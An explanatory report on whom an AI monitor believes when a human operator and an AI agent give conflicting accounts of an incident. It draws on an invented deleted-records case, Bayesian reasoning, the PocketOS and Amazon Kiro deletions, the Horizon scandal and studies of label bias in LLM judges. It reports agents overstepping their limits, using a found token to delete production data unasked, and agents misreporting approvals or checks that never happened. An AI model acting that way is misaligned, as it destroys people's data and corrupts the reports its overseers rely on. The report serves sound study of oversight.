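# Whose account an AI monitor believes when a human operator and another agent disagree

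## What does an AI monitor decide when two accounts of an incident conflict?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews what other parties did and reports, scores or blocks whatever looks wrong. Companies use monitors because language models now run commands and edit databases for them, often with no person watching each step. When that work goes wrong, the people and AI systems involved may give conflicting accounts, and the monitor has to judge between them. It may judge by the evidence, but it may also give a claim more or less weight because it comes from a person rather than another AI system.

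Incidents of this kind are common enough to catalogue. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI agent itself acted, and 81 of those ended in actual harm. (The resulting share, 24%, reflects what people publish, including many research demonstrations, so it is no estimate of how risky agents are in use.)

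Engineers already hand some investigations to AI. LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), an essay by an engineer who builds diagnostic agents, describes systems that pull logs and configuration files from across a company and produce findings that implicate particular teams. The writer recalls a 3 a.m. call about an outage whose cause, a database change, was obvious within twenty minutes. The group took another three hours to accept it because the team with the most senior person on the call had cast suspicion on the network engineers, and nobody wanted to challenge a director. The writer expects software to follow the evidence in situations where people defer to rank. Software may ignore rank, but a language model could defer to other things.

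### Parties, transcripts and role labels

A party is anyone or anything whose conduct the monitor judges. The operator is the human who instructs or supervises the AI systems in the incident. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting on its own, and a subagent is an agent that another agent has given part of a task. A tool is a program that an agent calls, such as a browser or a database interface. Some monitors review the whole incident afterwards, while others, such as the one in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop an action before it runs.

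A monitor built on a language model cannot directly observe these parties. It receives a transcript that an application has assembled from separate messages, each with a role label that identifies the kind of party speaking. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, special markers open every message and give its role. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 statement of how its models should behave, lists five roles: platform, developer, user, assistant and tool. The Model Spec, which DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, adds that the application always sets the role and the model never does.

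So the label is a claim by whoever wrote the application, and it can be imprecise. The same Model Spec describes "user" as the role for input from end users and also as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. Anthropic's interface has no separate tool role. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that tool results arrive inside "user" messages, in blocks of their own type, so a "user" message can contain a program's output as well as a person's words.

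A monitor usually judges a finished conversation that someone has pasted into a new message. The monitor receives this material in a particular slot, and labels inside the material, such as "operator" and "subagent", identify who did what. The monitor's builder chooses both the slot and the labels, and can change either without changing the facts of the incident.

### The deleted records

In an invented case, an operator gives an AI agent a job involving a company's old customer records. The agent passes the job to a subagent, which uses a database tool, and by evening the records are gone. The operator says she asked for them to be archived, but the subagent says the operator confirmed deletion. The tool's log shows a delete command sent with the subagent's credentials, the secret token that identifies it to the database.

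The monitor has three decisions to make here, and it is easy to run them together.

1. Did something go wrong? The missing records are a plain fact. But if the operator did confirm deletion, and the company wanted those records deleted, then the system worked as intended and she has merely changed her mind. Even this first decision leans a little on whose story is true.
2. Who did it? The log points to the subagent, or more exactly to its token. Another program holding the same token would have left the same line in the log. Language models reading long transcripts do not always get this step right either.
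3. Who is to blame? The operator may have confirmed something she did not read. The subagent may have invented the confirmation. Or the first agent may have turned "archive" into "delete" when it passed the job on, in which case both of the others could be telling the truth as far as they can tell.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) uses the term "single-incident causal analysis" for reconstructing what happened in one event and why, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Such a reconstruction answers the second question and supplies material for the third. According to the LeadDev essay, the machine should stop there and people should decide who or what is accountable. In practice, it is hard to reconstruct an incident without also judging accountability. A monitor that reports "the subagent deleted the records without authorisation" has already accepted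 the operator's account, because the dispute is about whether the deletion was authorised.

Psychologists treat contributing to an event as necessary but not sufficient for being responsible for it, and being responsible as necessary but not sufficient for deserving blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) uses this scheme to test language models. In one scenario, a general running an artillery exercise orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on that building anyway, and the soldier under the platoon leader's command also knows. All three helped cause the injuries, but they differ in what they knew and how free they were to do otherwise.

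The scheme has five dimensions. Applied to the deleted records, they come out as follows:

- *Intention* is whether the party performed the act deliberately. It concerns the act and not its outcome, so the delete command is fairly good evidence of it.
- *Voluntariness* is whether the party acted freely or under pressure or authority. If the operator confirmed, the subagent was following an instruction.
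- *Foreknowledge* is whether the party knew, or should have foreseen, what would result. The operator may not have known that this tool deletes permanently. The subagent may have had a warning to that effect in its instructions.
- *Controllability* is whether the party could in practice have prevented the outcome, for example because the tool gave the operator a chance to cancel.
- *Obligation* is whether the party had a duty to prevent it. The company's rules might require the subagent to ask before any destructive step, or require the operator to withhold delete rights from it in the first place.

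A log of commands is relevant to the first of these but hardly at all to the last, since duties come from contracts, policies and instructions. People can also honestly disagree when they have all the facts. Two psychology experts independently labelled the short scenarios used by Yu and colleagues, choosing among four levels of responsibility or blame for a character, and gave the same answer 86.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues then dropped the questions on which the experts differed, and the 32 language models they tested agreed only partly with the remaining labels. The scenarios were about people, and the models acted as judges, not monitors. A dispute between a person and a piece of software is probably harder to judge.

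### Accounts, records and what an investigator needs

An account is what a party says happened. A record is evidence produced independently of the parties' accounts, such as a system log of the commands that ran. In the example, the operator's and the subagent's statements are accounts. The tool's log is a record, but it contains only a command, a time and a token, and nothing about a confirmation. If the chat system stored the operator's original messages, those are also a record, even though they are her own words, because the system saved them before anyone had a reason to argue.

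The reasoning that many models write before they act often gives the best clue to why an agent did something, and it usually dates from before the dispute. But the agent wrote it, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action. It seems safest to treat it as the agent's own early account.

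Ezell and colleagues offer the fullest list of what an investigator of such an incident should have. Following aviation and other safety-critical fields, they treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups. System factors lie in how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and its scaffolding, which is the code that carries text between the model, the user and the tools. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools available and the information the agent received, including malicious text planted for it to read. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or execute properly. This last group classifies behaviour without presupposing a humanlike mind, so an investigator can take what a subagent "knew" to mean what was in the text it had received.

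To find out which factors were at work, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. For the deleted records that would mean roughly this:

| Information | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The operator's messages, with timestamps | Whether she wrote "archive", and whether any confirmation came before the delete command |
| Inputs and outputs of every model involved | Whether the first agent changed the request when passing it on |
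| System prompts and scaffolding logs | What rules the subagent had, and whether the surrounding code lost or altered a message |
| Reasoning traces | How the subagent interpreted the request, if the trace is faithful |
| Model version, settings and change logs | Whether a recent update altered its behaviour, and whether anyone can re-run the incident |
| Tool documentation, access rights, errors, and state before and after | Whether the archive function worked, who could use the token, and whether deletion was reversible |

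Much of this may be missing when the monitor begins its review. Logs contain private data, and companies do not keep them forever. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default and stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. Even full activity logs can leave gaps. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that operates a web browser, where the logs may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. This closely resembles the dispute over the deleted records, which concerns a confirmation instead of a click.

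### Two real disputes

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it hit a credential problem during a routine task. Crane writes that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored on the volume. When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent replied that he had never asked it to delete anything and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment.

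Crane calls this reply a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing". In the terms used above, it is an account, which the agent wrote afterwards at the request of the party who suffered the loss. The command that Crane published confirms the deletion but cannot confirm the guess.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account of the command, and both accounts say that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. They differ on why the agent was able to delete one. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned the company how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, though the process of creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Documentation from before the incident could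 settle much of this disagreement. Abdelwahab also wrote that Railway's interface checked only for a valid token, so it treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. The account of the harm also changed within a few days. Crane had reported three months of bookings gone, but confirmed on the Monday that the data was back, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

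The second dispute is closer to the example, because it sets a person against an AI agent. In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their costs failed in one region. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, after which Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action.

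The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it accepts that they were involved. It also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. All of these statements can be true without settling who was to blame, because the remaining disagreement is about control and duty. Whether the error was the engineer's or an AI failure depends on whether Kiro is considered an extension of the engineer or an agent.

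None of these sources reports that an AI monitor with access to the logs gave a verdict in either case. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of its outage, but neither the company nor the Financial Times mentions an AI system taking part in the postmortem.

Language models classified both cases from press coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which models read news articles and summaries, decide whether an event counts as an AI incident, and write the entry. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the agent's "autonomous decision" as the direct cause of the harm and leaves out the token and the design of Railway's interface. On Kiro, the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) mentions Amazon's explanation but sets it aside on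 the ground that the tool's autonomous actions were "central to the events". The OECD does not present these entries as its official view. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both sides of the Kiro case, but a machine-made classification on the same page lists the main cause as "AI". That field records which entity is *presented* as the main cause, so it may only reflect how journalists told the story.

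The Kiro entry is the closest case here to that of the deleted records: a language model had two conflicting accounts and no log, and it rejected the one that blamed a person. This is weak evidence of a bias against AI agents, because the OECD's system takes in only events already tagged as AI-related and defines an incident as one where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, which can be true even when a person was at fault. Someone would have to give the model the same articles with the engineer and the agent swapped to learn whether those labels affected its decision.

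## When does a party's role count as evidence?

Engineers and coding agents make different kinds of mistakes, so knowing which of them made a change is evidence about the case. If the model gave a different verdict when the engineer and the agent in the Kiro articles were swapped, that alone would not prove bias. The model is biased only if the swap moved its verdict further than that evidence justifies.

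Impartiality can be defined precisely enough to test. A monitor is impartial if a role label changes its verdict only to the extent that the label adds information missing from the evidence. Let H be a claim about the incident, such as "the operator ordered the deletion", E the evidence, and L the labels. The monitor's confidence in H should be P(H | E, L), the probability of H given the evidence and the labels together. If the evidence already contains everything about the parties that bears on H, this equals P(H | E), and swapping the labels should not change the verdict. If the evidence is incomplete, the labels may shift the verdict, but only in proportion to how often parties of each kind actually do what they are accused of.

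The label-swap tests described later are easiest to interpret on incidents that the record settles. Any change of verdict after the swap is then an error, and a tester can see that without knowing how often operators or subagents are honest. If the record is too thin to settle the incident, the tester needs those rates to judge whether the change is an error, and nobody has good estimates of them for most kinds of agent.

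### The right to approve and the likelihood of telling the truth

A swap can also change the facts. If the operator wrote "yes, delete them" in the chat log, she authorised the deletion. If a second subagent wrote it, nobody with the right to approve the deletion had done so, and the deletion broke the company's rules. A monitor that reaches different verdicts in these two cases is only applying the rules.

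Authority is a party's right to decide something, in this case whether the records may be deleted. Credibility is how likely a party's report is to be true. A managing director has more authority than a night clerk but may remember events less accurately. The operator's authority determines what effect her order would have, but it is not evidence that she gave one.

A language model could easily confuse a party's authority to give instructions with its reliability about facts. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the message roles to determine whose instructions prevail when they conflict. A model trained to follow that ranking might also come to believe the higher-ranked party on matters of fact.

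Authority does affect credibility indirectly, by giving each party a motive. Only the operator can approve the deletion, so the subagent is largely cleared of blame if she ordered it, and she is largely cleared if she didn't. Each party has told the story that suits it, so neither story is surprising.

### The deleted records in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the weight each statement deserves. The monitor starts with the odds of a claim before hearing anyone, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of information, which is the probability of seeing that information if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The figures below are invented.

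| Information | Probability if she ordered the deletion | Probability if she did not | Chance that she ordered it, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents of this kind | | | 30% |
| She denies giving the order | 0.4 | 0.98 | 15% |
| The subagent claims she gave it | 0.95 | 0.3 | 36% |
| The chat log contains no order | 0.02 | 1 | 1% |

In the third row, the probability that she gave the order and the parties made these two statements is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.114. The probability that she did not give it and they made the same statements is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.206. The first is about 36% of the total, so hearing both parties should make the monitor only slightly more inclined to think that she gave the order than it was at the start, when the probability was 30%. Its conclusion depends almost entirely on the chat log.

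In this example, the subagent's claim is stronger evidence than the operator's denial, even though the operator is wrong less often than the subagent when there was no order. The subagent's claim is about 3.2 times as likely if there was an order as if there was none. The operator's denial is only about 2.5 times as likely if she gave no order as if she gave one, because she would often deny an order she had given. Her admission would have been 30 times as likely if she had given the order as if she had not (0.6 against 0.02). A monitor with a single setting for how far it trusts operators will therefore misjudge some of their statements, since the same operator's admission deserves far more weight than her denial.

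Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two accounts are independent given the facts. This assumption would fail if the operator read the subagent's statement first and shaped her own to fit it, or if both relied on the same garbled summary from the first agent.

These numbers already account for each party's role. The 30% reflects how often operators turn out to have ordered such deletions, and the other figures reflect how often operators and subagents make false statements. A monitor can still go wrong by reasoning that operators rarely order deletions, so this one is probably telling the truth, and lowering the odds of an order again. Applying the 30% a second time cuts the chance of an order from 36% to 19% without any new evidence. If the monitor blames the subagent whenever it is at least 75% sure that there was no order, it should report this dispute as unresolved, because the two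 accounts leave it only 64% sure. Counting the role twice raises that to 81%, so the monitor blames the subagent instead.

Errors about credibility matter mainly when records are missing. Once the chat log is available, the same mistake only changes the estimated chance of an order from about 1% to about half of 1%.

The 30% figure may also be unreliable, because it depends on how investigators decided what happened in those past incidents. If they usually believed the operator when the logs were missing, the figure understates how often operators gave the order. A monitor that learns from its own earlier verdicts would make this error worse with every case.

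### Should the monitor trust the operator more, less or the same?

One argument for believing the operator is that she is accountable. Her employer can question her and dismiss her for lying, whereas a subagent loses nothing if its story turns out to be false. But she may also lose her job if she admits to giving the disputed order, which gives her a reason to lie. Accountability probably keeps people honest mainly when they expect someone to check, so it supports her word best where good records exist and the monitor has least need to rely on it.

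People also cite the operator's authority, which affects whether an order from her would have made the deletion legitimate but isn't evidence of whether she gave one.

A better argument is that agents misreport. Language models sometimes describe approvals that nobody gave or checks that they never ran. The 0.3 in the example allows for this. When there was no order, the subagent still claims there was one in 30% of cases, either because it invented the order or because the first agent changed the request. But a rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for its successor, or for the same model with different instructions. Knowing how often agents misreport is also of little use without knowing how often operators do.

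One reason to trust the operator less is that she has a motive to blame the subagent, which cannot be dismissed or take offence. Her colleagues may also find it easier to accept that the software failed. This is a good reason to set the chance of a false denial as high as 0.4, but that figure already accounts for her self-interest, so the monitor should not discount her word for it again. The subagent is not neutral either. It has no job to lose, but its developers may have trained it in a way that rewards appearing to have followed instructions.

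The operator's memory may also be poor, especially if she approved dozens of requests that day, while the subagent may still have the text of the request. If that text is the operator's own message, the monitor should read it directly. But it may instead be the first agent's paraphrase, or a summary made when the conversation grew too long, and the subagent could quote it accurately and still be wrong about what she said.

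Finally, the operator did not see what the agents did. This is a strong reason to discount her account of which command ran or which program sent it. But she is the only party with first-hand knowledge of her own intention, so it is a poor reason to doubt her about whether she gave an order. It would be a mistake for a monitor to trust her less on every question because she could not see the database.

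Because these rates are so unreliable, a builder might prefer to hide the roles and call everyone Party A or Party B. There are good reasons to do this. Testing becomes simple, because any change in the verdict after the labels are swapped is an error. The role labels may also be wrong. And a party that knows the monitor favours its role can exploit that, which gives builders a reason to ignore roles even when the favouritism is accurate on average.

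But a monitor that ignores roles still makes assumptions about them. If it starts at 50% and gives the two accounts equal weight, they cancel out and it stays at 50%, while the role-aware calculation gives 36%. If operators and subagents differ as the example supposes, the monitor is ignoring useful information. It also cannot tell whether anyone authorised the deletion, because that depends on which party was the operator. With the chat log added, though, the estimate is 2% without roles and 1% with them. When the records are good, ignoring roles barely changes the estimate of what happened. It therefore seems sensible to leave roles out of that estimate unless someone has measured the rates, and to use them when deciding who had the right to do what.

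### Unearned credibility

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* gives the best-known account of what goes wrong when a listener weighs people by the wrong features. She defines testimonial injustice as prejudice leading a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The accuser's injuries suggest a left-handed attacker, and Robinson's left arm is useless. This evidence makes the label, his race, redundant, but the white jury still convicts him because of it.

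Fricker accepts that a hearer who knows nothing else about a speaker has to rely on generalisations, and may do so if they are reliable. Prejudice, as she describes it, resists counter-evidence. An honest, unprejudiced mistake about a speaker's reliability is not a testimonial injustice. This fits the Bayesian picture fairly well. The 30% is a generalisation, and it becomes objectionable when the monitor does not revise it after the log arrives, or never checks where it came from.

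Fricker treats credibility deficits as the central wrong and thinks that giving a speaker more credibility than they have earned is not usually an injustice to that speaker. José Medina replied in a 2011 paper that credibility is comparative. He argued that the jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* disbelieved Tom Robinson partly because they gave too much credit to his accusers. The same applies to a monitor with two conflicting accounts. If the operator says there was no order and the subagent says there was one, any undeserved confidence in one account reduces the monitor's confidence in the other.

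Fricker's account concerns people, whom a hearer wrongs as knowers. Whether a subagent can be wronged this way is a separate dispute, and the definition of impartiality does not depend on it. Giving the subagent less credibility than the evidence supports is a problem even if the subagent has no interests, because the company will fix the wrong thing and nobody will correct an operator who did order the deletion. The injustice to a person is clearest in the opposite case, where the monitor gives a machine too much credibility.

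### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Fujitsu developed the Horizon accounting system for the UK Post Office. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed at their branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of faulty Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that exonerated subpostmasters en masse.

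English law had made Horizon's figures hard to dispute. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 statute made a computer's output inadmissible unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on changing this in 1995, and the Post Office was among the prosecuting organisations it asked, according to Computer Weekly. The commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic wording, which is about older machines: "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

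On paper this is moderate, because the burden moves to whoever relies on the software if the defendant can show that it may have malfunctioned. But *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, points out that the subpostmasters were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants and could not find the faults. The other side controlled the system containing the evidence that would have shifted the burden.

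The presumption also suggests that a computer is either working or not, and nine experts who advised the government in November 2020 called it unsafe for that reason, the Law Gazette reports. A large system can handle nearly every transaction correctly, and most of the evidence it produces in a particular kind of case can still be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one subpostmaster in a thousand steals in a given year and the software always detects it, but that it also reports a false shortfall at one honest branch in two hundred. The system is right about 99.5% of honest branches, but only about one reported shortfall in six comes from a thief. A court that presumes the computer was working will never do this calculation. Each wrongful conviction also makes dishonest subpostmasters look more common, so a prior that overestimates dishonesty can reinforce itself.

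The presumption was one cause, and prosecutors' failure to disclose known faults was another. Green insists that blaming the law does not make the managers and lawyers at the Post Office, or those responsible at Fujitsu, any less culpable. A better rule of evidence might not have helped much against a party determined to withhold what it knew.

Horizon also does not fit easily into Fricker's account, which depends on a prejudice against the speaker. Even without such prejudice, the law initially gave the machine more credibility than it had earned and gave less to anyone who contradicted it. Medina's version covers this more easily.

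The last row of the table above rests on the same assumption. The figures 0.02 and 1 mean that the chat log loses one order in fifty and never contains an order that she did not give. If it loses one in five, perhaps because operators also give instructions by phone, the chance that she ordered the deletion is 10% instead of 1%. If it loses half of them, the chance is 22%. A monitor should prefer records to accounts only to the extent that someone has checked how the records fail. A log that one party can edit or withhold is closer to that party's account than to an independent record.

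Reform in England and Wales has been slow. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026; Westminster Brief has a fuller transcript). Computer evidence would have remained admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. An opposition speaker complained that the call for evidence was already a year old. The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it, expecting the government to act through court rules instead.

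The main objection to abolition is that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a duty to prove reliability each time could clog the courts. Baroness Kidron had answered this in February, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, by asking, if such evidence is so pervasive, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?" Lord Arbuthnot added in March that France, Germany and India are all stricter and that their criminal courts still function. The objection is a good one against requiring proof in every case, roughly as the 1984 statute did, but much weaker against the amendment, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge. The harder problem, which Kidron raised in March, is how people can challenge a system they have no access to.

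The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). Members then approved draft changes, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts were meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, a much narrower aim than removing the presumption. Members signed the next set of rules at the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), where computer evidence was not on the agenda. Most of those rules, published as *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect on 5 October. They do not amend the part on hearsay, and none of these steps removed the presumption.

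If a broader reform comes, it may treat a monitor differently from its sources. The ministry proposed in 2025 to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but to exclude what a device merely captures, such as emails and text messages. Under that proposal, the reform would probably not cover the operator's stored messages but would cover a monitor's report about them.

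## Do language models believe people over other AI systems?

In the Horizon cases, courts trusted a computer's output over people's testimony. Experiments suggest that large language models (LLMs) may make the opposite error and believe people too readily, though this depends greatly on which people. Nearly all of these experiments used models to judge answers, stories or arguments, so conclusions about monitors are mostly inference.

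### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, made the most direct comparison. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. Each model first answered every question without help. Then the researchers asked again and added a sentence saying, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered "no". The group could also be friends or other LLMs, and could have one, three or five members. The researchers made up these groups and randomly set their answers to be right half the time, regardless of the source.

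The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources unanimously recommended it.

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other LLMs | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 |

These figures overstate how far the sources moved the models, because they include mistakes the models would have made anyway. On BoolQ, the models got 10 to 12% of the questions wrong on their own. Nine LLMs therefore added only about five percentage points of error, while nine experts added about 25.

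When nine friends backed the wrong answer, the models gave it about as often as when nine LLMs backed it, to within two percentage points on every dataset. So the models deferred to expertise, and merely being human gave a source no extra influence. The sample prompts that Bajaj and Tiganj publish describe the experts only as "domain experts" and do not contain the word "human". The researchers also did not include an expert machine, such as an AI system with a strong record in the field, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have deferred to one as much.

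It is also unclear whether this deference was a mistake, since experts usually do know more than friends. The researchers could check this with Llama 3.3 because they could read the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" on BoolQ. When nine experts backed the wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine LLMs and 2.31 for nine friends. Under Bayes' rule, these increases correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 2,900, 40 and 10.

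If the nine experts answered independently, a ratio of 2,900 implies only modest trust in each of them. Each expert contributed a ratio of about 2.4, which is the appropriate ratio for a source that is right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for an LLM and 56% for a friend.

The tested models got almost 90% of these questions right unaided. A single source that accurate deserves a ratio of about 8, and nine independent ones that agree would deserve a vastly higher ratio. But LLMs tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so agreement among nine of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent sources. The ratio of 40 for the group lies between these two extremes. Llama's weights may be wrong, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

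In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers, which is closer to a dispute between an operator and a subagent. Every question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the LLM right, so each source contradicted the model's first, unaided answer in exactly half of the trials. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often the model abandoned that answer and whose answer it switched to. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, show for each source the share of those contradicting trials in which the model switched to that source's answer.

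| Dataset | Human source | Answers that changed | Changes towards the human | Gave way to the human | Gave way to the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Expert | 7.1% | 91% | 13% | 1% |
| BoolQ | Friend | 4.1% | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| StrategyQA | Expert | 7.1% | 95% | 13% | 1% |
| StrategyQA | Friend | 4.0% | 38% | 3% | 5% |
| ETHICS | Expert | 12.7% | 81% | 21% | 5% |
| ETHICS | Friend | 9.5% | 28% | 5% | 14% |

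The striking percentages in the fourth column describe rare events. Even against an expert, the models kept their first answer at least about 80% of the time. When the human was a friend, the LLM was more persuasive than the human on all three datasets.

A model may treat an operator who is a senior database engineer much like an expert, and an operator who is an office worker using an agent for filing much like a friend. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test "operator" or "subagent" as a label. Their models also had fairly reliable answers of their own to fall back on, which a monitor often lacks. The models changed their answers most on ETHICS, where some had been right only 62% of the time unaided. A monitor that has two accounts and no log has even less basis for an answer of its own. However, the models had to reply with a single word, and a monitor that works through the evidence before it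 answers might behave differently.

### The same text under a different label

Several other studies keep a text fixed and change only its stated author. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In each pair, they labeled one text as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM, then swapped the labels.

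GPT-4o picked the first story 78% of the time when it carried the human label and 62% of the time when it carried the LLM label, a shift of 16 percentage points. Gemini's shift on the stories was 22 points. On the factual answers, the shifts were only 4 and 6 points, a net change of four and six verdicts out of 100 pairs.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found the same preference for the human label. The shift on the stories ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. On the factual answers, it was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3.

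Both papers define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but they calculate it by subtracting one selection rate from the other, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In this report's terms, the result is closer to a directional bias than to a flip rate, and the true flip rate may be higher.

Labels for status and date affected the models more than the label "human" did. On the factual answers, GPT-4o shifted by 7 points when the choice was between a human and an unknown source, but by 18 when the human was labeled "a human expert in the field". It shifted by 30 points when one answer was dated 2025 and the other 1950. On the stories, Qwen3 shifted by 74 points between an "educated" and an "uneducated" author. Status also mattered more than being human in the experiment with experts and friends.

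In both studies, the judges gave a short reason with each verdict, but these reasons would not have alerted a reader to any influence from the labels. In the first, the judges never mentioned a label. In the second, they mentioned human or LLM authorship in at most 2% of their reasons, even where the labels had changed many verdicts, and wrote about clarity, completeness or style instead. An auditor who finds no mention of roles in a monitor's explanations therefore learns very little about whether roles affected its verdicts.

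Germani and Spitale (2025) found a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccination policy and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten different attributions, which made 192,000 ratings.

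Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by between 0.34 and 0.85 points out of 100 for three of the models, compared with giving no author. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered their agreement slightly. For o3-mini, both attributions raised agreement, by 0.60 points for an LLM and 0.67 for a person. The gap between a person and an LLM was under one point for every model. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the press release for the version in *Science Advances*, states that models "generally trust humans more than other AIs". This is the right direction for most of the models, but it omits how small the difference was. The models also rated their agreement with an opinion, which is different from trusting its author.

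Nationality had far larger effects. When the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics. Its score for one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85 to 0. The model's reasoning was that someone from China should be expected to support the Chinese government's position. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a text against the views they expect its author to hold.

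If that is right, a monitor could make a serious mistake by doubting an operator's admission. An operator who admits that she ordered the deletion is also saying something unexpected, so a monitor that trusts out-of-character statements less would discount the statement that most deserves belief. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies tested admissions.

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found a preference for people. Both human and LLM judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as written by a human rather than an AI.

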